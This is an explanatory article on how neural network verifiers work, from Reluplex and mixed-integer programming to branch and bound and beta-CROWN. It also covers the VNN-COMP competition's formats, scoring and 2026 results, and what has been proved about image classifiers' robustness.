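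In the example above, Reluplex can keep making repairs without reaching an answer. Suppose it searches for an x with f(x) of at least 0.6. It might raise f, the first neuron's output and x to 0.6. The second neuron's input is then 0.1, so its output has to rise to 0.1, which lowers f to 0.5. Moving x to 0.7 raises the second neuron's output to 0.2, and f is 0.5 again. To escape such loops, Reluplex counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits it into two cases after the fifth, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. Once it splits the first neuron here, simplex finds a contradiction in both cases.

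Reluplex also tightens the variables' ranges during the search. If a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the current case is impossible. The split that caused the contradiction may be several levels back. If it was the fifth of eight nested splits, for example, Reluplex can abandon the sixth, seventh and eighth together.

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple, satisfiable properties of two ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit per property. Two of the four logic solvers solved none, and the other two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, solved three in about a second each and timed out whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one of them.

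### Mixed-integer programming

Gurobi's poor showing was not the last word on general optimisation solvers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, showed that such a solver can verify much larger networks if it starts with tight ranges. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable ReLU with input z in [l, u] and output h, Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

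h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, and h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a is 0, the third inequality forces h to be 0. If a is 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z. Stable neurons don't need this variable.

If the solver lets a take any value between 0 and 1, the four inequalities describe the triangle relaxation. Solvers start from this relaxed problem and then fix the whole-number variables one at a time. In the example, the relaxed problem gives 0.75, and fixing a for the first neuron gives 0 and 0.5, the same numbers as before.

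The ranges [l, u] matter because they determine how many neurons need a variable and how tight each triangle is. Tjeng and colleagues first compute them with interval arithmetic, then solve linear programs only for the neurons that remain unstable. On a convolutional MNIST network at a radius of 0.1, their verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average. When they computed the ranges over all possible images instead of the permitted box, the average rose to 58 seconds. When they widened each range to a symmetric one, as several earlier encodings had done, it rose to 4,598 seconds.

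"Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming" reports that its verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that makes an MNIST network choose a given wrong class. The Reluplex times came from another paper, so part of the gap may be due to hardware. The increase in scale is clearer, since the verifier was run on a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs and reached the 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images, although the network had been trained to make such proofs easier.

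### Branch and bound

Reluplex and mixed-integer solvers look quite different, but Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that both do branch and bound. They first rewrite the property so that it holds exactly when a single number, computed by an extra layer at the end of the network, is always positive. In the example that number is 0.6 − f(x). The verifier then repeats four steps:

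1. Pick an undecided case.
2. Split it into smaller cases.
3. For each new case, compute a lower bound on the number, and evaluate the network at one or more points.
4. Stop if a point gives a negative number, since that point is a counterexample. Discard every case whose lower bound is positive, and keep the others for later.

The verifier has proved the property when no cases remain. In the example, the first lower bound is −0.15, and splitting raises it to 0.6 in one case and 0.1 in the other.

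Verifiers can differ in how they bound a case, how they split it and which case they take next, and a designer can change each of these independently. Bunel and colleagues tested such changes on 188 properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Their best combination solved 98.4% of the properties with a limit of one hour each, while Reluplex solved 79.3% with a limit of two hours. The best combination spent about 1.8 seconds on each case, six times as long as Reluplex, but needed far fewer cases. One reason was that it recomputed the ranges of all the hidden neurons after every split. Planet, an earlier verifier, used the same relaxation but built it only once. It took about 1.5 milliseconds per case, but did much worse than a variant that split the same way and rebuilt the relaxation. The best combination also needed fewer cases because it estimated the effect of each candidate split before choosing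 one, which cut the number of cases by about a factor of ten.

### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

In the example, x is both the network's input and the first neuron's input, so one split divides the range of both. In larger networks, the verifier has to choose whether to split the range of an input or of a hidden neuron.

ReluVal splits the input box in two by halving one input's range, bounds the output over each half with symbolic intervals, and repeats where necessary. It picks the input that it estimates can move the output most, multiplying the width of each input's range by the largest gradient the output can have with respect to that input. If the gradient for an input cannot change sign within a box, the output only rises or only falls as that input grows, so ReluVal checks just the two ends of its range. Different boxes can run on different processor cores, and ReluVal moves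 work between threads to keep them busy because some branches go much deeper than others. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, Wang and colleagues found that ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex.

Splitting the input ranges works badly when there are many inputs. Wang and colleagues prove that cutting each input range into N parts shrinks the overestimation by a factor at least proportional to N, but this produces N^d boxes for d inputs. Halving the ranges of all five ACAS Xu inputs makes 32 boxes, while halving those of all 784 pixels in an MNIST image makes about 10^236. Halving only one range achieves little when there are many inputs. If all inputs have the same range and a first-layer neuron gives them equal weight, halving one of five input ranges narrows the neuron's range by 10%, while halving one of 784 narrows it by 0.06%.

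*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives two further reasons. Comparing all the candidate inputs before each split takes longer as their number grows. In a large network, inputs are also only a small share of the places where a verifier could split, so one that splits only on inputs may miss the most helpful splits.

Neurify instead splits neurons, using a method called directed constraint refinement. It picks the neuron with the largest estimated gradient from the unstable neurons that remain after symbolic linear relaxation, and makes two cases, one where the neuron's input is positive and one where it is not. Neither case needs a relaxation at that neuron. A linear solver then checks each case for a permitted input that could violate the property under the remaining relaxed constraints. If it finds none in either case, the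 property holds. Otherwise Neurify splits another neuron.

Wang and colleagues measured the gain from refinement on a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs. At a radius of 5 grey levels, symbolic linear relaxation alone left 58 of 100 images undecided, and adding refinement reduced this to 12. At 10 grey levels, the number fell only from 100 to 90. They also say that ReluVal always timed out on fully connected MNIST networks at radii of 5 or more. This seems inconsistent with the earlier ReluVal paper, which reports proofs for 39.4% of 5,000 images at radii up to 5, though the networks and time limits may have differed.

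Input splitting still has advantages when there are few inputs. Each case remains a box, so the verifier can easily tighten the ranges in every layer. No case can be empty, whereas splits on several neurons can contradict one another and leave a case empty. Bunel and colleagues found that changing only the kind of split made little difference on ACAS Xu. PyRAT splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

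### Telling real counterexamples from false ones

A relaxed problem can have solutions that the network cannot produce. In the example, the relaxation allows f = 0.75 at x = 0.5, where the true output is 0.5. So when Neurify's linear solver returns an input, Neurify runs the network on it. If the output satisfies the property, the counterexample was false and Neurify splits another neuron. ReluVal tests the midpoint of each box instead of a solver's solution, and reports a counterexample only if the network violates the property there. Reluplex and mixed-integer solvers report an input only once every ReLU constraint holds exactly, so their counterexamples are real, apart from rounding errors.

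Bounding is mostly wasted effort if the property is false, since no bound can prove the case that contains the counterexample, so many tools, such as SuperSimple, begin with an attack. NNV first tries a fixed number of simulated inputs, as Ladner and colleagues describe. Agate, a new entrant in 2026, runs an attack and a branch-and-bound search in parallel.

However, an attack cannot replace the search, because it can miss counterexamples. Tjeng and colleagues determined that one network misclassified, or could be made to misclassify, exactly 48.98% of MNIST test images at a radius of 0.4. Projected gradient descent, an attack, had found only 39.22%. It was most likely to miss an image when the nearest counterexample was close to the edge of the permitted box.

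### β-CROWN: splits without a linear solver

For several years, splitting neurons meant solving linear programs, which was slow. Bound propagation was much faster and ran well on GPUs, but it could not make full use of a split. For example, suppose a neuron's input is x − y, where x and y are each between −1 and 1. When the neuron is active, x − y is at least 0, so the permitted inputs form a triangle instead of a square. CROWN's last step minimizes a linear function by setting each input to one end of its range, which can choose a point outside the triangle.

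CROWN could treat a split neuron as linear, but it did not enforce the condition that came with the split. Its bound therefore also covered inputs outside the case and was looser than necessary. Even when every neuron was split, the bound could be too loose to prove the case, so the search was not complete without extra checks by a linear solver.

β-CROWN brings the condition into the calculation with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for turning a constraint into a term of the formula. Suppose that backward substitution has produced the lower bound 2x − y for the case x − y ≥ 0. Over the whole square its minimum is −3, at x = −1 and y = 1, but that point is not in the case. For any β of at least zero, subtracting β(x − y) can only lower the formula inside the case, so

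2x − y − β(x − y) = (2 − β)x − (1 − β)y

is still a valid lower bound there, and its minimum over the square is easy to compute:

| Multiplier β | Lower bound for the case |
|---|---|
| 0 (split ignored) | −3 |
| 1/2 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 |

The true minimum in this case is −1, so β = 1 gives an exact answer. If the split neuron is inactive, the verifier adds β times its input instead of subtracting it. In a deep network, β-CROWN makes this adjustment when backward substitution reaches the split neuron's layer, then continues towards the inputs. Each split neuron has its own multiplier β. Gradient ascent improves the multipliers and the slopes α together, and a poor choice of either loosens the bound without making it wrong.

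The multipliers also let the verifier rule out impossible cases. In the one-input example, the first neuron cannot be inactive (x ≤ 0) while the second is active (x ≥ 0.5). If both multipliers equal β, the added terms are βx − β(x − 0.5) = 0.5β. The lower bound therefore grows without limit as β grows, and the verifier discards the case once the bound is positive.

As with α-CROWN, the best possible bound matches that of a linear program with the same ranges, but this linear program also includes the split conditions. The bound is generally tighter if gradient ascent improves the ranges too. The calculation consists mostly of matrix operations, so a GPU can bound a large batch of cases at once. *Beta-CROWN* reports that the resulting search was up to three orders of magnitude faster than searches based on linear programs on a common set of CIFAR-10 problems. A user can also stop the search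 early and keep the lowest bound among the remaining cases, which is still sound.

### Cutting planes and learned clauses

Besides splitting more neurons, the verifier can tighten a case by adding cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that can link several neurons at once. Mixed-integer solvers have long used them, but β-CROWN could not include them because its multipliers applied only to conditions on single neurons.

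*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) removes this restriction. Its method, GCP-CROWN, gives any linear inequality a multiplier and optimises that multiplier on the GPU along with the others. A mixed-integer solver supplies the inequalities, or cuts, and branch and bound uses the tighter bounds. The combination gave the best results of its time on several benchmarks. According to the paper, cuts designed for neural networks might be stronger and quicker to find than those from the general-purpose solver.

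BICCOS finds such cuts in the search itself. Suppose the verifier has proved a case in which neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 is inactive. No counterexample can combine those two states, and with a 0/1 variable for each neuron, as in the mixed-integer encoding, this becomes

a₁ + (1 − a₂) ≤ 1.

An inequality that lists every split in the case is of little use, because the rest of the search tree already excludes that exact combination. If the proof depended on only a few of the splits, an inequality that lists just those splits also applies to other branches. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) reports that BICCOS solves benchmarks that were too large for earlier cutting-plane methods. α,β-CROWN now includes both GCP-CROWN and BICCOS.

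NeuralSAT uses the same kind of information in logical form. It builds on conflict-driven clause learning, the technique behind modern solvers for problems such as 3-SAT. The solver represents the state of each ReLU as a true-or-false variable. After it assigns each variable, a second component uses bounds and linear programming to check whether a counterexample is still possible. If none is, the solver identifies which assignments caused the conflict and records a clause that forbids them together. In the case above, the clause would be "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 2 is active". Whenever the search later makes neuron 1 active, this clause forces neuron 2 to be active without a split.

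Reluplex already used conflicts to decide how far to backtrack. A learned clause applies for the rest of the search, so one contradiction can rule out many cases. NeuralSAT's developers say it needs no tuning for individual benchmarks, and it entered every benchmark in the 2026 competition's regular track.

### Choosing the next split

If each case takes about the same time to bound, the running time depends on the number of cases, which in turn depends on which neuron the verifier splits first. Trying every unstable neuron would find the best choice for the next step but would take too long. BaBSR, introduced by Bunel and colleagues in 2019, quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the one with the highest estimate. Filtered Smart Branching uses those estimates only to make a shortlist, then computes proper bounds for each candidate and picks the split with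 the largest improvement. Other researchers have trained a graph neural network to make the choice. A bad prediction wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, because the verifier still has to bound every case.

If the property is false, visiting cases in a good order can lead the verifier to a counterexample much sooner. If the property is true, the verifier must eventually close every case, so changing the order saves little unless the search learns from the cases it closes. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales that entered in 2026, draws on Monte Carlo tree search to find counterexamples sooner. This technique, best known from game-playing programs, returns more often to branches that have looked promising but occasionally tries the others.

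Some recent gains come from shrinking cases before splitting them again. If CROWN's linear lower bound is already positive on part of a box, only the rest needs more work. Clip-and-Verify, which α,β-CROWN added in 2025, removes such parts and also tightens the ranges of hidden neurons, whether the search splits inputs or neurons. Kaulen and colleagues report that it cut both the problem size and the total running time by more than half on networks that certify the stability of a control system. CORA splits inputs and neurons at the same time and repeatedly shrinks the region that could still contain unsafe inputs.

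The 2026 runner-up, vibecheck, combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, optimised slopes and mixed-integer programming with a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

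## How are verifiers compared?

Most of the speed-ups described so far come from researchers who tested their own tools on problems they chose, which makes the results hard to compare. Wang and colleagues reported how many images Neurify could settle at a fixed radius, while Zhang and colleagues reported the average radius that CROWN could certify. Time limits and hardware also differed, as in the comparisons with Reluplex by Bunel and colleagues and by Tjeng and colleagues. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, add that dozens of papers appear every year, many with new benchmarks as well as new methods, and that researchers may put extra effort into tuning their own method to the benchmarks they chose.

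VNN-COMP, held every year since 2020, is the field's main attempt to compare verifiers on equal terms. The first edition only partly succeeded. Eight teams ran their tools on their own computers, which had 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 GB of memory, and the organisers named no winner. In 2021 the organisers began running every tool themselves on rented cloud machines of equal cost, and they required common file formats. Since 2022 an automatic system has installed and run the tools.

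### Common formats for networks and properties

Competitors receive each network as an ONNX file, a standard format for exchanging trained networks, and each property as a VNN-LIB file, which lists the conditions a counterexample must meet. For local robustness, a counterexample is an input in the permitted box for which some other class scores at least as high as the original one. If no input meets the conditions, the property holds.

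Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB assumes a single network with one input and one output. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is too narrow. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a network is monotonic, meaning that raising an input never lowers the output. A counterexample is a pair of inputs with x ≤ x′ but f(x) > f(x′), so the query has to apply the same network to two inputs. Under version 1.0, the engineer first had to merge two copies of the network into one ONNX file. The verifier then checked a different file from the one in use and could not reuse the bounds from one copy for the other.

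In version 2.0, a query can refer to several networks and specify that two of them are identical, or that they have the same structure but different weights, which is useful for comparing a network with a retrained or compressed version. A query can also set conditions on the values in hidden layers. Networks can have several inputs, such as a photograph and its metadata.

Benchmark designers had been working around the old format. LinearizeNN, for example, tests whether an aircraft-taxiing controller stays close to a linear function of its inputs. Its designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer so that the output conditions could refer to them. Version 2.0 still requires some workarounds. Its only arithmetic operations are addition, subtraction and multiplication, so a benchmark about power grids has to build sines and cosines into the network.

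Version 1.0 also had no formal grammar, and different tools accepted slightly different files. Its queries could not specify whether a verifier should treat numbers as exact or as the rounded values computers use. Version 2.0 requires a number type, and the type "real" explicitly permits the verifier to ignore rounding. All 24 benchmarks in the 2026 regular track came with a version 2.0 file, and four of the six in the extended track existed only in that version.

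### The 2026 rules

Each VNN-COMP instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns nothing. A tool that guessed would have to be right more than 15 times out of 16 to gain points. The organisers dropped the bonus for speed in 2024, according to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*.

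The organisers then divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the points of the best tool on that benchmark and multiply by 100. A tool's total score is the sum of these results over all benchmarks, so every benchmark counts equally, however many instances it has. The control benchmark cersyve has 12 instances and the text benchmark safeNLP has 1,080, so solving one more instance adds about 8.3 to the total on cersyve and about 0.1 on safeNLP.

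Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which should add up to no more than six hours. Ladner and colleagues record that two of the 2026 benchmarks exceeded this, LinearizeNN with 15 hours and the power-grid benchmark with 11.5. The tool teams vote on which benchmarks to include. Benchmarks with votes from at least half of the participants form the regular track, which had 3,373 instances in 2026. Any other benchmark with at least one vote goes into the extended track, which had 245 instances and a separate ranking. Each team chooses between a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU and one with fewer processors and a GPU.

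### Results in 2026

Eleven teams entered 13 tools. The table shows the top four tools in the regular track and SuperSimple, which came ninth. The highest possible score in that track was 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Instances settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 (94%) |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 (92%) |
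| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 (79%) |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 (78%) |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 (46%) |

α,β-CROWN also won the extended track, with the maximum score of 600. Vibecheck was second with 574 and PyRAT third with 478.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, one of the organisers, entered SuperSimple as a baseline. It uses only an attack, CROWN and α-CROWN, with no branch and bound. It ran without a GPU but still settled nearly half of the instances, mostly by finding counterexamples. It found slightly more counterexamples than NeuralSAT and 85% as many as α,β-CROWN. But it produced only 27% as many proofs as α,β-CROWN, so branch and bound matters mainly for properties that are true.

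A baseline can also show when a benchmark has become too easy to separate good tools from simple ones. On cora, a set of image classifiers, SuperSimple settled 147 instances and the two best tools settled 152 each.

### Earlier winners and their methods

α,β-CROWN also came first in 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025. The runner-up was different each time: VeriNet from Imperial College London in 2021, MN-BaB from ETH Zurich in 2022, PyRAT in 2024 and NeuralSAT in 2025. There is a conflicting account of 2024. George Mason University's *George Mason’s ROARS lab retains its ranking as a leader in AI* (2025) puts NeuralSAT, the university's own tool, in second place that year, whereas the competition report lists it eighth out of eight. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear.

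In 2020 every team used CPUs. By 2022 the top three tools all ran on GPUs and used branch and bound, and the top two also added constraints that link several neurons. Brix and colleagues conclude from the first three years that successful tools use GPUs to solve tight relaxations efficiently. The 2024 results are a partial exception, because the tools in second to fifth place all ran on the machine without a GPU. In 2026, however, the top eight all chose a GPU machine, and Ladner and colleagues again describe the best tools as GPU-based bound propagation combined with branch and bound.

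The problems have grown as well. The largest network in 2020 had about 856,000 parameters, and the largest in 2022 had 138 million. The number of benchmarks rose from five in 2020 to 30 in 2026.

### Vibecheck, a verifier written with AI

The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, was new to the competition. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University spent two months developing it, mostly using Anthropic's model Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software made by telling an AI model what is wanted and letting it write the code. Vibecheck mostly combines published methods, but its developers describe its branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new".

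The same laboratory also entered nnenum, which has competed since 2020. It came eleventh and settled 1,378 instances, fewer than half of Vibecheck's 3,108. α,β-CROWN, which finished just ahead of Vibecheck, builds on a series of papers that began with CROWN in 2018.

Verification probably suits this way of working unusually well. The main algorithms are published, and 15 of the 24 regular benchmarks have 2022, 2023 or 2024 in their names, so a developer could test each new version of the code on very similar problems. A program can also check a counterexample quickly. Mistaken proofs are harder to notice, but the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from Vibecheck in the regular track. The result is evidence that AI can help a small team quickly combine known methods into a leading tool, but it is weaker evidence that AI can help invent new methods.

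### What the scores hide

Teams may tune their tools to each benchmark. In 2022 some tuning was specific to individual networks, which tools could recognise from their statistics. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* that participants fix their settings before the organisers publish the final test sets, which limits this tuning. But the settings can still make a large difference, and someone with a new network has to find good ones without a team of experts. α,β-CROWN's developers publish their competition version separately and recommend the main version for any other purpose. NeuralSAT runs without such tuning, so its score may be a better guide to what an ordinary user would get.

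Groups with a tool in the competition proposed at least 13 of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 regular track. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven, one of them with outside collaborators. Bak's group proposed three, and VNN-COMP lists Bak as one of its two general chairs. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and it does not explain α,β-CROWN's high score. Even if the tool earned full marks on all seven of its team's benchmarks, it must have averaged nearly 97 out of 100 on the other 17. However, the top two tools are 65.4 points apart, less than a single benchmark is worth, so a different selection of benchmarks could have reversed their order.

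The total score also favours tools that support more kinds of network. Bright handles only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks and entered 11 benchmarks. It averaged 91 points on those and settled 2,048 instances. NNV settled 1,991 but finished two places higher because it scored on more benchmarks. A user with a plain ReLU network might well prefer Bright.

Tools with similar totals may solve different problems. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* measured how much each verifier adds to a collection of others, and found that the best ones tend to complement each other rather than one dominating. In the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum and PeregriNN both did well on fully connected networks, but each solved many instances that the other could not. Running two verifiers can therefore be more useful than running only the top-ranked one.

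The percentage of benchmark instances that a verifier settles does not predict how many it would settle on ordinary inputs, because designers often select instances for difficulty. For the benchmark on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the designers removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. SuperSimple then proved nothing on it, although it found all 33 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found. Selection also had a large effect in another benchmark, Challenging Certified Training. Its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and about 5% timed out. The designer then chose 60 properties for the competition, deliberately including many slow ones and 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN failed to settle 22 of the 60, or 37%. It still scored 100 on this benchmark, because no other tool did better.

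The competition also runs tools differently from normal use. It restarts them for every instance, whereas an engineer would usually check many properties of one network and could reuse earlier work. Each instance also has its own time limit, so working on a hopeless case until the limit doesn't hurt a tool's score. In practice it would often be better to give up early and move on, as Brix and colleagues point out in their review of the first three years.

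The scores also don't measure progress from one year to the next, because the best tool on a benchmark gets 100 however many instances it solves, and the set of benchmarks changes. Running new tools on old benchmarks would not measure progress reliably either, since teams tune their tools for the current ones. The organisers kept one image benchmark from 2020 as an unscored extra in 2021 and 2022, but so few of its instances remained unsolved that it could hardly show any improvement. ACAS Xu now has the same problem, since three tools solved all 186 of its instances in 2026. Even so, Ladner and colleagues' ideas for future competitions include scored benchmarks for tracking progress, along with limits on tuning.

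## What has been proved about digit and object recognition?

Proofs about image classifiers began with MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Very small networks do well on MNIST, so even a tool that could handle only such networks could prove something about a classifier that works. One of the networks that Wang and colleagues used to test Neurify has only 48 ReLUs, in two hidden layers of 24, and still classifies 96.59% of digits correctly.

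The radius is also easy to picture as a change in grey level. On a scale of 0 to 255, a radius of 5 lets a black background pixel rise to 5 at most, which still looks black. On a scale of 0 to 1, a radius of 0.1 equals 25.5 of those grey levels. At a radius of 0.5, every image's box contains the same uniform mid-grey picture, so no network can be robust at that radius around two images that it puts in different classes.

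Researchers typically try to prove that a digit classifier is locally robust around one test image at a given radius. At radius 5, a pixel with grey level 200 may take any value from 195 to 205. That includes values like 198.3, which no stored image contains, so a proof covers slightly more than necessary. Researchers repeat the process for 100 or 1,000 images and report the share for which they could prove robustness.

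### Early results on MNIST

In 2018, Wang and colleagues ran ReluVal on a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons and an accuracy of 98.28%. Of 1,000 random test images, ReluVal proved 956 robust at radius 1 and 721 at radius 2, and the share dropped quickly towards zero at larger radii. They give no time limit for these runs.

These counts help explain the paper's figure of 39.4% of 5,000 images at radii up to 5, which seemed to conflict with ReluVal's timeouts. The 5,000 are probably the same 1,000 images counted once at each radius from 1 to 5. The 39.4% would then represent 1,970 proofs, 1,677 of them at radii 1 and 2, leaving at most 293 at radius 5.

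Neurify went further the same year. The table shows how many of 100 random images it proved robust and, after the slash, how many it found a counterexample for. The rest reached the time limit of one hour per image.

| Network | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 5 | Radius 10 | Radius 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 24 | 85 / 15 | 73 / 27 | 71 / 29 | 34 / 66 | 4 / 96 |
| Two layers of 50 | 100 / 0 | 89 / 11 | 68 / 26 | 9 / 74 | 5 / 83 |
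| Two layers of 512 | 96 / 0 | 87 / 4 | 79 / 8 | 33 / 6 | 27 / 23 |
| Convolutional, 4,804 ReLUs | 100 / 0 | 98 / 1 | 86 / 2 | 1 / 9 | 0 / 20 |

The network with two layers of 512 neurons has the same shape as the one in the ReluVal tests and almost the same accuracy (98.27%). At radius 2, Neurify proved 87% of images robust, compared with 72% for ReluVal. At radius 5, Neurify proved 79% robust, while ReluVal proved few if any.

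Intermediate radii are the hardest to decide. On the convolutional network, the number of undecided images peaked at radius 10 and had halved by radius 25. At small radii, the bounds are tight enough for a proof. At large radii, counterexamples are so common that the search soon finds one, as it did for 55 of the 100 images at radius 25. At intermediate radii, the bounds are too loose for a proof and counterexamples are too rare to find easily.

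With only 100 images, a share such as 79% could easily be off by eight percentage points. For the network with two layers of 512, Neurify found eight counterexamples at radius 5 but only six at radius 10, even though any counterexample at radius 5 is also one at radius 10. Either the images differed between radii or Neurify missed some counterexamples. The paper's summary table also appears to swap two totals for the convolutional network. The detailed results for that network add up to 476 proofs and 91 counterexamples.

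Neurify also found counterexamples in cases where the Carlini–Wagner attack, one of the strongest of the time, failed. Wang and colleagues ran the attack on 60 queries that Neurify had refuted on the three fully connected networks. With 20 random starting points, the attack succeeded on 47% of them.

Tjeng and colleagues were the first to determine the exact adversarial error of an MNIST classifier. At a radius of 0.1, their mixed-integer verifier found counterexamples for 4.38% of samples and proved the network robust on the rest. Earlier work could only bound the error between the share of images on which an attack had succeeded and the share on which a verifier had failed to prove robustness.

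The network that Tjeng and colleagues verified has the same layout as Neurify's convolutional network, with 16 filters in the first layer, 32 in the second and then 100 fully connected neurons. The radii are also almost the same, at 25.5 grey levels for Tjeng and colleagues and 25 for Neurify. At that radius, Neurify proved no images robust in an hour per image, while the mixed-integer verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average. A better method can explain only part of this difference, because at least 55 of Neurify's 100 images had real counterexamples and no verifier could have proved them robust. Tjeng and colleagues' network was also trained to minimise a guaranteed bound on the worst-case error.

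The solver needed hardly any search for that network, exploring 1.91 cases per image on average and none for at least half of the images. Tjeng and colleagues say their verifier can handle large networks because many of the ReLUs are stable within the permitted box, and because the verifier can drop any digit that it can show never gets the highest score.

### Photographs in 100 and 200 classes

MNIST no longer has its own benchmark in the competition's regular track, although digit classifiers still appear in mixed sets such as cora. Two harder benchmarks, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes), use colour photographs. Their networks are residual networks (ResNets), in which shortcuts carry a layer's input past the next few layers and add it to their output. The larger CIFAR-100 network has 19 convolutional and two linear layers, close to a standard ResNet-18.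 The other two networks each have 17 convolutional and two linear layers.

Ladner and colleagues report the following results for 2026:

| | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Networks (parameters) | 2 (2.5 and 3.8 million) | 1 (3.6 million) |
| Varying inputs | 3,072 | 9,408 |
| Radius | 1/255 | 1/255 |
| Time limit per image | 100 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Instances | 200 | 200 |
| Best tool | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck |
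| Proved | 127 | 139 |
| Refuted | 33 | 39 |
| Undecided | 40 | 22 |

A radius of 1/255 is one level of brightness in each colour of each pixel, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record. The MNIST network of Tjeng and colleagues withstood changes 25 times as large on more than 95% of samples. So the networks verified on harder images are much larger and distinguish many more classes, but their guarantees are much weaker. The smaller CIFAR-100 network also classifies only about 55% of test images correctly, and the TinyImageNet network only about 35%.

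The settled shares, 80% and 89%, come from filtered sets of images. The designers removed images that plain CROWN could verify and kept some with known counterexamples (about 18% on CIFAR-100) to catch unsound tools.

A rough correction is possible for the smaller CIFAR-100 network. CROWN alone proves it correct and robust on 29% of all test images, and a standard attack fails on 40%, so the true share is between these. Most of the benchmark's instances come from the 11% of images that CROWN cannot prove and the attack cannot break. Across both networks, α,β-CROWN proved 76% of the instances it did not refute (127 of 167). If it proved the same share of that whole 11%, it would certify about 38% of all test images, close to the 40% upper limit.

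Tools' results differ more on these benchmarks than on digits. On TinyImageNet, Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN each produced 139 proofs, while NeuralSAT produced 100 and PyRAT 75. All four found between 35 and 39 counterexamples, so they differed almost entirely in the number of proofs. Much larger classifiers, such as VGG-16, and those with different architectures, such as vision transformers, pose other difficulties.

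### Sheared digits and moving cameras

All the results so far let each pixel change independently, but most real-world changes affect many pixels together. If a room gets brighter, for example, every pixel value rises, and a single number b describes the change from x to x + b.

A verifier can handle such changes if somebody writes them as a function G that turns a few numbers z into an altered image. The property is then:

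for all z in Z: the network f assigns the image G(x, z) to class c.

If G is a neural network, f and G together form one larger network that an ordinary verifier can process. The set Z may have only a few dimensions even though the image has hundreds of pixels.

The distribution-shift benchmark, from the developers of the verifier Marabou, works this way. Its G is a generative model trained to shear MNIST digits, which slants them like italics. G takes the original digit and a short code that describes the shear. The property fixes the digit and lets the code vary within a small region around a typical value. The combined network has 792 inputs, and 784 of them are the fixed pixels, so apparently only eight numbers vary.

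Six tools settled all 72 instances in 2026, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to the other eight. Even SuperSimple, which never splits a case, proved 53 of the 64.

Each proof covers every image that the generator produces from the permitted codes. It covers every real shear of the digit only if the generator can produce them all from those codes, which the query does not check. If the generator never produces some slanted form of a 4, the classifier may fail on that form despite the proof. A counterexample may also be misleading, because the generated image may not be a sheared digit at all.

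MetaRoom covers small movements of a robot's camera as it views an indoor object. The networks sort images of 32 by 56 pixels into 20 classes. MetaRoom uses a dense cloud of points measured in a room to compute the image from any camera position. It moves the camera along one axis or rotates it about another, and records the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes. Those ranges form the input box. The query doesn't include the camera's position, so the verifier treats the 5,376 inputs as varying independently.

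A box that bounds each pixel separately allows too many images. Suppose a bright edge slides from one pixel to its neighbour, so that the first falls from 200 to 180 while the second rises from 50 to 70. The box also allows 200 and 70 together, which no camera position produces. A proof over the box covers all the real views if the recorded ranges are right, but a counterexample may be an image the camera could never take.

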